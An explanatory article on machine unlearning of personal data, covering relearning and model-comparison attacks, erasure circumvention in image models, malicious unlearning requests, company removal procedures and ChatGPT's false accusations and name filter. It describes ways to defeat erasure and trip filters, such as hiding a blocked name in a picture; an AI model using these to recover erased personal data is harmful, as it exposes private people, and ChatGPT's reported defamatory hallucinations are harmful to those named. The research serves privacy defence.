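The first two methods had clearly only suppressed the facts, because unrelated questions could not have taught the model the answers. JensUn's result depended on long training. A version with only 200 steps of unlearning recovered to 23% after retraining on the related topics.

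In a harder test, the researchers retrained the JensUn model on the erased questions for two of the five events and asked about the other three. It correctly answered 3 of 60 questions after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. Training it on half of the 20 Salem questions brought back the answer to one of the other ten. Rounding its weights to 8 or 4 bits restored none of the erased answers. The model still worked, since a judge rated its general answers about as highly as the original model's. There was no control model that had never known the facts, so it is unclear whether the nine correct answers were memories, but this matters less with so few than it would with a high score.

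The result probably would not hold for a whole person. JensUn trained on the same 100 questions that the researchers later reworded for the test, so every fact tested was on the list. Talvik's own list would be incomplete. Singh and colleagues used passages about ten celebrities to erase them from Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. Before any attempt at relearning, the model could still complete 16.3% of the fill-in-the-blank sentences and answer 6.1% of the direct questions. With 20 celebrities, the figures were 20.4% and 16.9%.

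The historical facts resemble Talvik's data in that the original model had much lower confidence in them than in facts about celebrities, so success did not depend on fame. But they are matters of public history, and the relearning tests used one model with 3 billion weights and questions in English.

These tests also judged JensUn by the answers the model generated. The private-information study had shown that a model can rank a refusal above the true answer but still rank the true answer above every false one. JensUn also trains the model to refuse, so it might leave the same ranking. If the company used JensUn on Talvik's number, it should check that the true digits are neither unusually likely nor unusually unlikely.

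## Effects of one person's removal on other people and on the model

Even if Talvik's number never reappears, removing it changes weights that the model also uses for Orav, the other singers and everyone else. Benchmarks measure part of this effect as a loss of related knowledge, but their scores don't show whether a removal makes other people's data easier to extract. Most benchmarks also cover only a single removal, while a company that offers erasure will receive many requests.

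### Damage to what the model knows about others

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) uses the term collateral forgetting for damage to other knowledge that retraining would have avoided. If the company deletes the newspaper story, even a retrained model will know less about Orav because of what the company chose to delete. If the unlearned model also forgets Orav's home town, which it learned from a page that nobody asked to delete, the unlearning method caused that loss.

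The study proves for simple models that this damage concentrates near the removed data. In linear regression, one step of gradient ascent on a deleted point x_f shifts the prediction for another point x_q in proportion to

x_q · x_f

Points that resemble the deleted one are therefore affected most.

A language model can represent two sentences similarly because they have the same form. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) found that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid", 84% as strongly. A model can make "Paris" less likely by losing the link with France or by losing the meaning of "capital". A crude attempt to remove Talvik's number could likewise damage the model's recall of every other number on the choir's list.

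Removing one person can also reduce a model's recall of similar people. *AUVIC* (2025) used gradient ascent to remove Donald Trump from a model that handles images and text. Recall fell to 11% for Joe Biden and 23% for Boris Johnson, but stayed high for Taylor Swift. These people are famous and the similarity was visual, so the result can't be used to estimate the effect on relatives of a private person, such as a bookkeeper. Those relatives may still be affected, because names that end in the same word can share an entity cell.

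The damage also depends on how much a model's representations overlap before unlearning. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared models at the same level of forgetting. Under two unlearning methods, the model with the most overlap lost about four times as much other knowledge as the models with the least. Under a third method, it lost only 1.3 times as much.

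Protecting other people can leave some of the erased person's data in place. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) tested models that handle images and text, and counted a fact as recovered if any line of questioning produced it. Nationality was recovered in 82.67% of cases and medication in 98.67%, compared with 30.67% for ID numbers and 32% for addresses. Training on the people to be kept keeps reinforcing values they share with the erased person. Guessing may also raise the figures for facts with few possible values.

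### How a removal exposes someone else

In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tested whether removing the most exposed items from a dataset makes the rest more private. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small labelled photographs, and an attack that tries to detect whether a photograph was in a model's training data. They trained 200,000 small models on random halves of the set, removed the 5,000 photographs that were easiest to detect, and trained new models on the rest.

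The attack originally detected 1.5% of the training photographs, at a setting that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 unseen photographs. Among the 45,000 that would remain, it detected only 0.1%, so the removal should have improved privacy 15-fold. After retraining, however, the attack detected 0.6% of those same 45,000, because removing the most easily detected photographs had made some of the others easier to detect.

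Carlini and colleagues ruled out several explanations. Two independent sets of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 easiest photographs to attack, so chance was not responsible. Nor was the smaller training set, because removing 5,000 random photographs changed the attack's success very little. Adding 5,000 mislabelled photographs from a different collection did not protect the rest, which ruled out the explanation that the removal had freed capacity for the models to memorise other items.

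Their explanation is that very unusual items mask slightly less unusual ones. They compare this to a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier whose boundary depends only on the training points nearest to it. If someone deletes those points, the boundary depends on the next nearest ones and reveals information about them instead. In neural networks the effect was local. For each of ten photographs that had become much easier to detect, removing only the 25 most influential other photographs produced more than half of the increase.

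Extracting an item from a model is more serious than detecting that it was in the training data. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* found a similar pattern with email addresses that a model outputs in full. The researchers inserted addresses from the Enron emails into Wikipedia text, each only once, and trained the full-sized GPT-2 further on the result. They then prompted it with 25,000 random snippets of web text, deleted every address it produced from the training text, and repeated the extra training, starting again from the original GPT-2. The new model produced different addresses. The same prompts stopped producing addresses only after four rounds of removal.

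Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. To rule out chance differences between training runs, the researchers trained five control models on the unchanged text. These revealed fewer distinct addresses than the models trained after a removal. The original model had assigned unusually high probabilities to the newly exposed addresses, which suggests they were close to extraction before the deletion.

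Adding people to the training text can also expose others. The researchers could extract more than seven times as many addresses from one tenth of the collection after they added the other nine tenths to the training text. Shared names seem to be part of the reason. In another test, 177 addresses became extractable only after the model had trained on later text. When the researchers removed matching names from that later text, only 10 of those addresses became extractable. Training on a new page about another Talvik might therefore make Mira Talvik's details extractable.

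Removing random data barely changed the attack's overall success in Carlini and colleagues' experiment. But Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models*, removed a random 10% of an image collection, retrained, and found that many of the remaining images had become easier to detect. Both results can be true if other images became harder to detect. These experiments removed about a tenth of the data, while Talvik's request concerns three pages. Because the effect is local, removing three pages could still matter to a few people, especially the other singers on the choir's list.

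### Requests that arrive one after another

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, put five models through as many as 300 consecutive requests to remove invented personal, copyrighted and harmful text. They scored each model by its closeness to a comparison model trained only on the data to keep:

score = max(0, 1 − |a/b − 1|)

Here a is the unlearned model's result and b is the comparison model's. If the comparison model gets 0.4 on the erased facts, an unlearned model that gets 0.3 scores 0.75. A model that gets 0 scores 0, because it does worse than one that never saw the facts.

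The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. The last two columns are percentages of correct answers after all 300 requests.

| Method | Erased data, after 60 → 300 requests | Kept data, after 60 → 300 requests | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.0 | 58.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.25 → 0.12 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 58.4 | 50.8 |
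| The same with a drift penalty | 0.66 → 0.59 | 0.68 → 0.60 | 61.2 | 53.0 |
| ALKN | 0.84 → 0.60 | 0.80 → 0.62 | 62.2 | 57.1 |
| FIT | 0.90 → 0.73 | 0.88 → 0.71 | 65.6 | 57.0 |

Gradient ascent had ruined the model by the 60th deletion request. FIT, the team's own method, kept general abilities almost intact, but its scores on the erased and kept data still fell by about a fifth between the 60th request and the 300th.

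Xu and colleagues attribute much of the collapse to repetition. Requests often share wording, and each one lowers the probability of the shared words until the model can barely use them. FIT therefore skips passages that resemble earlier requests, unless leaving one out noticeably changes the model's error. The exception is needed because "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob" are almost identical but concern different people. FIT also selects a harsher or gentler unlearning method for each request and changes only the most relevant quarter of the layers. Every line of a choir list has the same form, so the company would have to check that the filter had not skipped Talvik's line as a repetition.

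The damage from removals depends on their order as well as their number. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026), which introduced ALKN, found that a removal within a sequence did more damage than an equally thorough removal done on its own.

Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, tried to keep requests from interfering with one another. Each layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix. After every request, their software stores the main directions of the inputs that the erased text produces, as perpendicular unit columns of a matrix V. It then changes each later update G to

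G′ = G(I − VVᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. For any input x within the stored directions, G′x = 0, so the update leaves the layer's response to that input unchanged. In practice the protection is approximate, but it should keep a new request from reviving earlier erased facts or from pushing them down further at the expense of other knowledge.

The researchers removed ten TOFU authors from Llama 3.2 3B in five requests. Gradient ascent lowered the model's utility score from 0.667 to 0.224 when used alone and to 0.566 with the projection. Refusal training lowered it to 0.056 alone and to 0.477 with the projection. In another test, the researchers removed 20 real celebrities, four at a time. After the fourth request, utility was 0.004 with gradient ascent alone and 0.498 with the projection.

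However, the stored directions leave less room for later changes. The software stores up to 256 directions per layer for each request, so twelve requests could fill a layer with 3,072 inputs and prevent any further update to it. Storing fewer directions would postpone this but weaken the protection.

Belieni and colleagues also tested ALKN, and its utility fell to 0.040 within five requests, although Xu and colleagues found it usable after 300. The two teams used different models and data, and each compared ALKN with its own method, so a company could not assume that either ranking would hold for its model.

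A method that protects the model may also remove less of what the model is meant to forget. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested four consecutive unlearning requests on news text. With one method, the model lost 37.1% of its score on retained knowledge between the first and fourth requests. An addition to the method reduced this loss to 3.0%, but the forgetting score fell from 0.839 to 0.604.

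### What two versions of a model reveal

Someone who can query the model before and after Talvik's removal may be able to tell from the differences that she asked to be removed. Qian and colleagues measured this risk in image classifiers that they retrained from scratch, so the leak did not come from faulty unlearning. By comparing only the labels that the old and new models assigned, an attacker could identify removed chest X-rays with 81.3% accuracy. An ordinary attack on the old model alone was 50% accurate, no better than guessing. For photographs of celebrities, comparing the two models gave 68.0% accuracy.

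*Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that removed text can be recovered by comparing the language models from before and after the removal. The researchers made the old model by giving Llama-2-7B extra training on TOFU, and the new one by repeating that training without a tenth of the data. Their attacker knows the first half of a removed text and looks for continuations to which the old model gives a higher probability than the new one does. The old model alone completed 9.3% of the removed texts exactly, and comparing the two models raised this to 13.3%. For a smaller model, Phi-1.5, on the news and book benchmark MUSE, the share rose from 10.1% to 22.4%. The new models alone completed 1% or less.

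The company might process requests in large batches so that no individual stands out, but that may not be enough, because the share of data removed had little effect on Wu and colleagues' results. Withholding token probabilities would block their attack on a private model, unless the attacker had saved the old ones and could still obtain the new ones, but it would not help if the weights were published. Qian and colleagues tested a defence that trains a model's internal representations to carry less information about the removed data, along with several defences against other attacks. They concluded that existing defences have limited effect.

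### Requests that harm someone else

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, studied unlearning requests that look legitimate but damage knowledge nobody asked to remove. A model's representations of different entities overlap, so an attacker could request the removal of permitted entities to damage what the model knows about a protected one, such as a medical term or a demographic group.

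The researchers tested this attack on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with a separate model scoring the answers from 0 to 1. Requests selected for their overlap lowered the average score on the protected entities by 0.331, while the same number of random requests lowered it by 0.052. The selected requests lowered the score on unrelated knowledge by only 0.082. One damaged model answered a question about Nintendo by repeating the word "known". The names in the requests often had little in common with the targets, so an employee who read the requests would probably not notice the attack.

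The attackers in these tests could choose from as many as 100,000 entities in a public database. If a company checked identities, Talvik could request only her own removal, so an attacker would need help from many suitable people. Identity checks would not prevent accidental damage, which Li and colleagues also consider possible.

Their defence checks for overlaps with a list of protected entities before the removal and repairs the affected ones afterwards. In Llama, the attack lowered the average score on its targets from 0.84 to 0.42, and the repair brought it back up to 0.78. But the repair also raised the score on the entities the company was supposed to remove, from 0.40 to 0.56. If Talvik had been one of those entities, the repair would have partly undone her removal.

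Li and colleagues compared the overlap test with checking the model's answers after the removal. With one question per entity, the check missed 25% to 35% of the targets that the overlap test had flagged as vulnerable. With three questions, it missed 5% to 18%. Some of those targets may not have been damaged, so these figures are upper limits on the damage the check missed.

### What a developer would have to measure

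Some testing can happen before a removal. *PreUnlearn* (2026) trains a small auditing model to predict how much a forget set will damage knowledge in the same field and in unrelated fields. For Talvik, the closest group should include her relatives, people with the same name, her colleagues and everyone else named on the three pages. Before and after the removal, the developer could record the model's probabilities for true facts about these people and for made-up alternatives. A fall in the probability of Orav's true home town would suggest collateral forgetting, and a rise in the probability of another singer's true number would suggest exposure.

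Developers need to repeat these tests after every batch of removal requests. Carlini and colleagues stress that a privacy audit applies only to the exact training data behind the model it examined, so someone who was safe before other people's removals may not be safe afterwards. The developer would also have to check that people erased in earlier batches were still erased and that the model had kept its general abilities. A company that expects thousands of requests would need trials that run well beyond 300.

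Full retraining avoids collateral forgetting and the buildup of damage from earlier edits. But it does not restore what the model had learned about Orav from the newspaper story, and it does not stop anyone from comparing the old and new models.

Retraining could also expose someone else. The company could audit the new model before release and, if another singer's number had become extractable, delete that number and retrain again. In the experiment with email addresses, this took four rounds. Four short rounds of extra training on GPT-2 take little compute, but for a large model each round would require another full training run.

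## Faces and likenesses in image models

Suppose the old staff directory also shows a photograph of Talvik next to her name. An image model trained on the page may learn to connect the two. An image generator produces pictures from written prompts, so someone could type her name and get her face. A multimodal language model accepts pictures along with text, so someone could upload her photograph and ask for her name or employer. The same model can also answer questions that contain only her name. A method that blocks one of these routes may leave the others open.

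### From a name to a face

Stable Diffusion, a widely studied open generator, is a diffusion model. During training, the program represents a picture as a list of numbers z and mixes it with random noise ε:

z_t = α_t z + σ_t ε

As t increases, α_t shrinks and σ_t grows, so the picture gradually disappears into the noise. The model learns to predict the noise from the mixture and the picture's caption. To create a new picture, it starts with pure noise and removes it gradually, typically over 50 steps. Cross-attention layers let the words of the prompt influence each part of the picture. Training also includes pictures without captions, so the model can generate pictures without a prompt. Its ability to generate a face is therefore partly separate from the link between that face and a name.

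Most research on concept erasure targets the link. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, removed up to 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in three steps:

1. In "a photo of Bill Clinton", information about Clinton also leaks into the model's representation of the other words. The software changes the cross-attention weights so that these words behave as if the prompt named a broader category, which for Clinton would be a person. A formula gives the change directly, much as in ROME.
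2. The generator draws eight pictures of each celebrity. The software marks where the person appears and trains a small set of added weights until the name has little influence on that area.
3. A second formula merges all the sets of added weights into one change.

A generator draws a vague human outline first and the features of a particular person later. Step 2 therefore concentrates on the later stages, so that erasing Bill Clinton does not affect pictures of Bill Murray. The table shows how often celebrity-recognition software identified the right person in the generated pictures.

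| Version | 100 erased celebrities | 100 other celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| Step 1 only | 67.8% | 85.1% |
| All steps, without the focus on later stages | 18.7% | 61.8% |
| Full method | 4.3% | 84.6% |

Erasing 100 people made the others about a tenth less recognisable. The balance between erasing and preserving worsened as removals rose from 10 to 100, and Lu and colleagues warn that this could keep the method from scaling to thousands.

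Erasing one person from an image model can damage its pictures of other people, partly because faces share a lot of structure. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) measured this damage with FID, a score that rises as two sets of pictures become less alike. When an existing method erased Bruce Lee, the score was 13.11 for Tom Cruise and 5.08 for Melania Trump. A new method that tries to separate a person's identity from general face structure reduced the scores to 5.89 and 4.37.

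The wording of the training prompts also affects how well erasure works, as it does in text models. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) erased ten celebrities by training on varied prompts about each one. This removed them more thoroughly than training on the bare name and did less damage to the likenesses of 15 other celebrities.

A low recognition rate can also be misleading, because a picture with no face in it counts as a successful erasure. In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) checked pictures that several erasure methods produced for erased celebrities. With ESD, an older method, only 66% to 74% of the pictures contained a detectable face.

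### Erased faces that came back

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested seven erasure methods. They left each altered model's weights unchanged and searched for an artificial word that would make it draw what had supposedly been erased, and they succeeded with all seven. The people in their tests were Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie.

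The search uses example pictures, so it might have taught the model something new. To check, Pham and colleagues tried it on concepts that were probably missing from Stable Diffusion's training data. They also trained a small model on handwritten digits with one digit left out, then searched for that digit. The search worked much worse in both cases, which suggests that the erased faces had survived in the weights. The researchers concluded that the erasure methods were probably acting as input filters, even though these methods had changed the weights.

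### Removing the face as well as the name

Newer methods resist such searches better, but some still change only how the model handles the name. TEA alters just the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers for the generator. It is trained until a second network can hardly distinguish prompts about the erased person from harmless ones. After Farashah and colleagues erased ten celebrities, two attacks that searched for prompts recovered them in 4.0% and 0.8% of pictures.

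The drawing component is unchanged, so it must still contain whatever it had learned about those faces. In a test on nudity, the researchers also moved altered encoders from one generator to another, and the encoders worked without further training. If a company published its weights, a user could put the original encoder back.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, changed the drawing component itself. They took 50 pictures of Taylor Swift and gave each one the face of a person who does not exist, keeping the pose, clothing and scene. The training program adds noise to the original picture but sets the model a different target from the noise it added:

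target = (z_t − α_t z_new) / σ_t

where z_new is the edited picture. Suppose one number is 1 in the original and 0.5 in the edited version, the noise is 0.2, α_t is 0.8 and σ_t is 0.6. The mixture is then 0.92. A prediction of 0.2 would lead back to 1, while the target, about 0.87, leads to 0.5. The model thus learns to complete a half-drawn picture of Swift as someone else. It practises this both with and without the caption, and a further term keeps its predictions for the edited pictures close to the original model's.

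The next table gives the percentage of pictures that recognition software identified as Swift. STEREO, a method from 2025, repeatedly searches for prompts that restore the erased person and trains the model against them.

| Test | Original model | ESD | STEREO | VisualErase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts with her name | 100 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Most successful of six attacks through text | 100 | 98 | 0 | 8 |
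| Attack without text | 100 | 96 | 94 | 6 |

STEREO blocked every tested way of producing Swift's face from text, but the model could still generate it. Xiang and colleagues inspected the eight VisualErase pictures that the software had flagged in the text attacks and saw no resemblance to her in any. In a separate test on Van Gogh's style, the attack without text succeeded in 66% of cases after training only with captions, and in none after training without captions was added.

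This is good evidence that the name and the face need separate treatment, but the face test covers only one very famous person. The attack without text works backwards from an image to a starting point from which the model can draw it, so some of its success could come from a general ability to draw faces. Testing it on someone who was never in the training data would show how much. None of the seven attacks retrains the model, and Pham and colleagues regard retraining on example pictures as the trivial way to restore an erased concept.

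### Models that read pictures

A multimodal language model converts a picture into numbers that its language component can process alongside words. *PRMU* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test whether such models can forget 1,080 real public figures. An unlearning method receives only the model, a name and one photograph. If the method needs training text, the model generates a biography, a list of facts and some questions and answers about the person.

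The benchmark has about 51,000 text questions and 41,000 questions with a picture. They cover the erased people, five "neighbours" of each, and a set of unrelated people. The researchers chose the neighbours by occupation, nationality, birth year, fame and facial similarity. A standard test, MMBench, measures general ability.

The table shows how Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B scored on open-ended questions after 150 people were removed from it at once. The scores measure overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. SGPE is the benchmark team's own editing method.

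| Questions | Before | Gradient ascent | SGPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased people, text only | 0.777 | 0.593 | 0.399 |
| Erased people, with picture | 0.647 | 0.503 | 0.368 |
| Neighbours, text only | 0.752 | 0.585 | 0.578 |
| Neighbours, with picture | 0.596 | 0.483 | 0.346 |
| Unrelated people, text only | 0.763 | 0.600 | 0.605 |
| Unrelated people, with picture | 0.629 | 0.499 | 0.352 |

Gradient ascent damaged knowledge of other people almost as much as knowledge of those it was supposed to erase. SGPE was more selective on text questions, but on picture questions it damaged knowledge of unrelated people about as much as knowledge of the erased ones. The general test did not reveal this damage, as its score stayed at 0.900 with SGPE and fell only to 0.876 with gradient ascent. Both altered models still correctly answered more than 94% of multiple-choice text questions about the erased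 people, which means much of the information was still accessible.

In the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SGPE lowered the score on text questions about erased people from 0.606 to 0.119, but the score on picture questions only from 0.528 to 0.414. The model could largely no longer recall information about these people from their names, but it kept most of its ability to do so from their faces. The benchmark team reports that picture questions generally revealed more remaining knowledge, although the Qwen3-VL-8B results above do not show this gap.

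SGPE's design may explain this. It keeps the original weights and adds a correction when the input resembles the erased person, checking text and pictures separately. If it does not detect the person in a new photograph, the correction stays weak and the model's output changes little. SGPE is also closer to suppression than removal, because anyone with the weights could leave the correction out.

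### Ten methods under one evaluation

PRMU doesn't include a comparison model that never saw the erased people, but Chen and colleagues used one when they compared ten methods with their toolkit, OPEN-MMUNLEARNING. The test data, MLLMU-Bench, covers invented people and real celebrities. The methods had to erase a tenth of the invented people and keep what the model knew about everyone else. Gradient difference and MIP-Editor, which edits paths of neurons that carry information about the person, tied for the best overall score. Higher scores are better in every row.

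| Measure | No unlearning | Never saw the erased people | Gradient difference | MIP-Editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.622 | 0.638 | 0.647 | 0.647 |
| Forgetting | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.781 | 0.717 |
| Retained knowledge and ability | 0.421 | 0.444 | 0.400 | 0.451 |
| After 4-bit rounding | 0.752 | 0.768 | 0.915 | 0.761 |
| After brief retraining | 0.759 | 0.760 | 0.772 | 0.752 |
| Questions without the picture | 0.574 | 0.611 | 0.594 | 0.562 |
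| Altered versions of the picture | 0.688 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.810 |

In the first two columns, the model with no unlearning scored almost the same as the one that had never seen the erased people, so these measures could hardly detect whether a model had the knowledge. With altered pictures, the model that had never seen the people still gave the supposedly recovered answer in a third of cases, presumably by guessing. A probe of internal states did no better, since both models scored above 0.98 out of 1 for forgetting.

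The ranking of the methods is therefore weak evidence about erasure. The team also chose the best version of each method using the same questions it used for the reported scores, and it advises against reading much into small differences. At least on this test, methods designed for multimodal models had no clear advantage. They averaged 0.613 overall, compared with 0.623 for methods adapted from text models.

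### Private people's faces

None of these experiments involves erasing a real private person's face. The PRMU team used public figures because researchers cannot publish private people's data, which others would need to repeat the test. Lu and colleagues chose only celebrities whom Stable Diffusion could already draw recognisably, and later studies reuse their list. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025), for example, took its 50 targets from it. Ordinary people's faces come up more often in legal cases, including orders to delete face-recognition models.

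An image generator may not associate Talvik's name with her face. In that case, the eight pictures that MACE needs would show strangers, and training on them would not help erase her face. VisualErase could work from real photographs, but the company would have to collect several dozen of her. The company would also need different software to check the result, because a celebrity detector would not recognise her.

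Text and image models also differ in what an outsider can supply. Removing Talvik's phone number from a model's weights eliminates one source for someone who does not know it. But someone with her photograph already has her face, and could train a public generator on it or edit the photograph with a model that was not trained on images of her. Erasure can stop a model from producing her face when a user types her name, but it cannot stop people who have her picture from making new ones.

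## What companies do when someone asks to be removed

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral all let people raise concerns about personal data in their models, but none offers, in its published instructions, to make a model unlearn a person. Most of the procedures deal with what a chatbot outputs, so a request can succeed without any change to the model's weights.

### What people can ask for

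The most detailed instructions are in OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. Anyone, even without an account, can ask OpenAI to keep certain personal details out of ChatGPT's answers. Talvik would have to send the details, links to chats that show them, her reasons and proof of identity. OpenAI would then weigh her privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. Her lack of a public role and the age of the staff directory would help her case. If ChatGPT had accused her of fraud, she would have to supply evidence that this was false, because OpenAI does not investigate disputed facts itself.

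The links could be the hardest part to provide. If ChatGPT rarely gives out her number, she may never see it do so and would have no chat to link to.

Shorter instructions from other companies include Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, a help page from Anthropic on its training data, and Mistral AI's *How can I exercise my GDPR rights?*. Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) adds a warning about requests that concern training. Saltman quotes Meta's form in *Stop Meta AI From Using Your Facebook Data*, on the website of Redact, which makes software for deleting old posts.

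| Company | What people can ask for | Limits the company states |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keeping their details out of ChatGPT's answers | Corrections depend on "the technical capabilities of our models" |
| Google | Correcting false details in Gemini's answers, or objecting to the use of their data | None in the instructions for these requests |
| Anthropic | A review of an answer from its chatbot, Claude, that contains their data | It has limited ability to find one person's data in the training text |
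| Meta | A review of an AI answer that contains their data | It does not let people see, correct or delete data about them from third parties |
| Mistral | Deleting their account and the data Mistral stores | Requests about training face "technical limitations" |

OpenAI's limit comes from its *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026. Anthropic was more explicit in its *Notice On Model Training* (2024). It promised a reasonable effort to correct false outputs but warned that the complexity of its models might make this impossible. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes the same warning from Anthropic's privacy policy.

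OpenAI and Anthropic explain publicly how their models store information. OpenAI writes in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that its models "do not store or retain copies of the data they are trained on". A model contains no file with Talvik's three pages, but the extraction studies showed that weights can reproduce text without containing a file of it.

OpenAI says it also takes steps before anyone complains. It leaves out websites that collect large amounts of personal data, removes duplicate pages, and trains its models to decline requests for private details. Removing duplicates should reduce memorisation, but it may not help Talvik much, because her number is on three different pages rather than three copies of one page. Training a model to decline these requests suppresses the details without removing them from the model.

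Meta has a separate form for people who object to its use of their public posts. Meta warns on the form that it may still process information about them if other people mention them in public posts or share pictures of them. For data from the wider web, Meta asks for detailed information and supporting documents, according to *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a notice from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI).

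There are few figures on how often removal requests succeed. OpenAI received 751,976 deletion requests from users worldwide in 2024 and completed about 98% of them at least in part, according to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026). It also received 76,626 correction requests. But OpenAI does not separate simpler requests to delete an account or a conversation from requests to remove someone from ChatGPT's answers. The average response took less than 72 hours, which suggests that most requests were of the simpler kind.

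### A wrong birthday and a false murder

The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints over ChatGPT's output about people. On 29 April 2024, it complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure.

According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date. It said it could block answers to certain prompts, such as those containing Schrems's name, but only by blocking all information about him. It also failed to disclose what data it held about him or where the data came from. noyb asked the authority to investigate, fine OpenAI, and order it to answer Schrems's request for his data and bring its processing into line with the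 law.

OpenAI's answer makes some sense for a filter. If ChatGPT was guessing the date, a filter that blocked one wrong date would not stop it from producing another, and the weights would contain no stored date to delete. But editing methods such as ROME can correct a fact in a model, though not reliably for every wording, so it is too strong to say that nobody can.

The Austrian authority tried to settle the dispute and told noyb that, if that failed, it would send the complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European establishment. By 20 January 2025, the complaint had reached Ireland's Data Protection Commission. noyb's log of the case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending in December 2025, about 19 months after it began.

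The second complaint concerns a Norwegian man who asked ChatGPT about himself. ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his children and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI saying ChatGPT falsely accused him* (Smith, 2025) quotes the man on his fear of what would happen if the answer spread in his community.

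noyb filed this complaint with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025. In noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), the group asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune its model, meaning to train it further, so that it stops producing false results. It also suggests a fine. An OpenAI spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the complaint was about a version of ChatGPT that had since gained online search, which improved its accuracy. noyb agrees that ChatGPT no longer calls the man a murderer, but argues that the false information may still be in the model.

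The remedy noyb asks for might not remove the false story, since many unlearning methods that rely on further training failed recovery tests. noyb itself doubts that anyone can be sure of erasure unless OpenAI retrains the entire model, but even that might not be enough in this case. Jansen points out in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that a hallucination is new content, not a copy of an error in the training text. If no web page ever called the man a murderer, there is no page to leave out of the training text, and the retrained model could invent a similar story.

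Accurate pages can also contribute to a false answer. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* describes an earlier case in which ChatGPT falsely described a court reporter as a criminal, confusing him with the people whose trials he had covered. A chatbot could make the same kind of mistake about Talvik because her name appears in a story about disputed accounts. Asking a chatbot about it also carries a small risk, because noyb notes that OpenAI uses ChatGPT conversations for training by default, so a false answer could end up in a later model's training data.

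This complaint has also moved to Ireland, where the Data Protection Commission was the lead authority by 30 June 2025, according to noyb. Jansen reports that the commission was still handling the case on 14 October 2026.

### Names that ChatGPT would not print

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". Any conversation in which the name came up ended with a message such as "I'm unable to produce a response". Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five more names with the same effect, including those of two American law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. It attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's output before it reached the user. The names caused no errors in OpenAI's services for developers, so the block applied to the chatbot, not the model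 behind it.

OpenAI told The Guardian that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and it lifted the block. It added, in a statement quoted by Mind Matters, that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that other names still triggered the error and that OpenAI would not explain why.

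At least one of the names belonged to someone who had complained. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely claimed he had been in prison for bribery. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, and according to Ars Technica, this may have been the first name filter. Turley had written publicly about false claims that ChatGPT made about him, but he said he had never sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him.

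This kind of filter matches strings of characters, so it blocks answers about everyone called David Mayer, whichever one the user means. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who would be unable to get help sorting a class list because it includes a pupil with that name. If OpenAI filtered Mira Talvik's name, it would also block answers about anyone else called Mira Talvik, and Talvik herself could not use ChatGPT to write a job application with her name on it.

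Other people can exploit a name filter. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint letters in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture. A website owner could add a blocked name to a page to keep ChatGPT from processing it.

The block also drew attention to the people it may have been meant to protect. Users compiled lists of the names and speculated about who had asked for privacy. A filter for Talvik's phone number alone would be less conspicuous and wouldn't affect other people with her name. But it would have to detect the number with different spacing, with or without the country code, and written out in words.

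### Deleting the source and keeping the model

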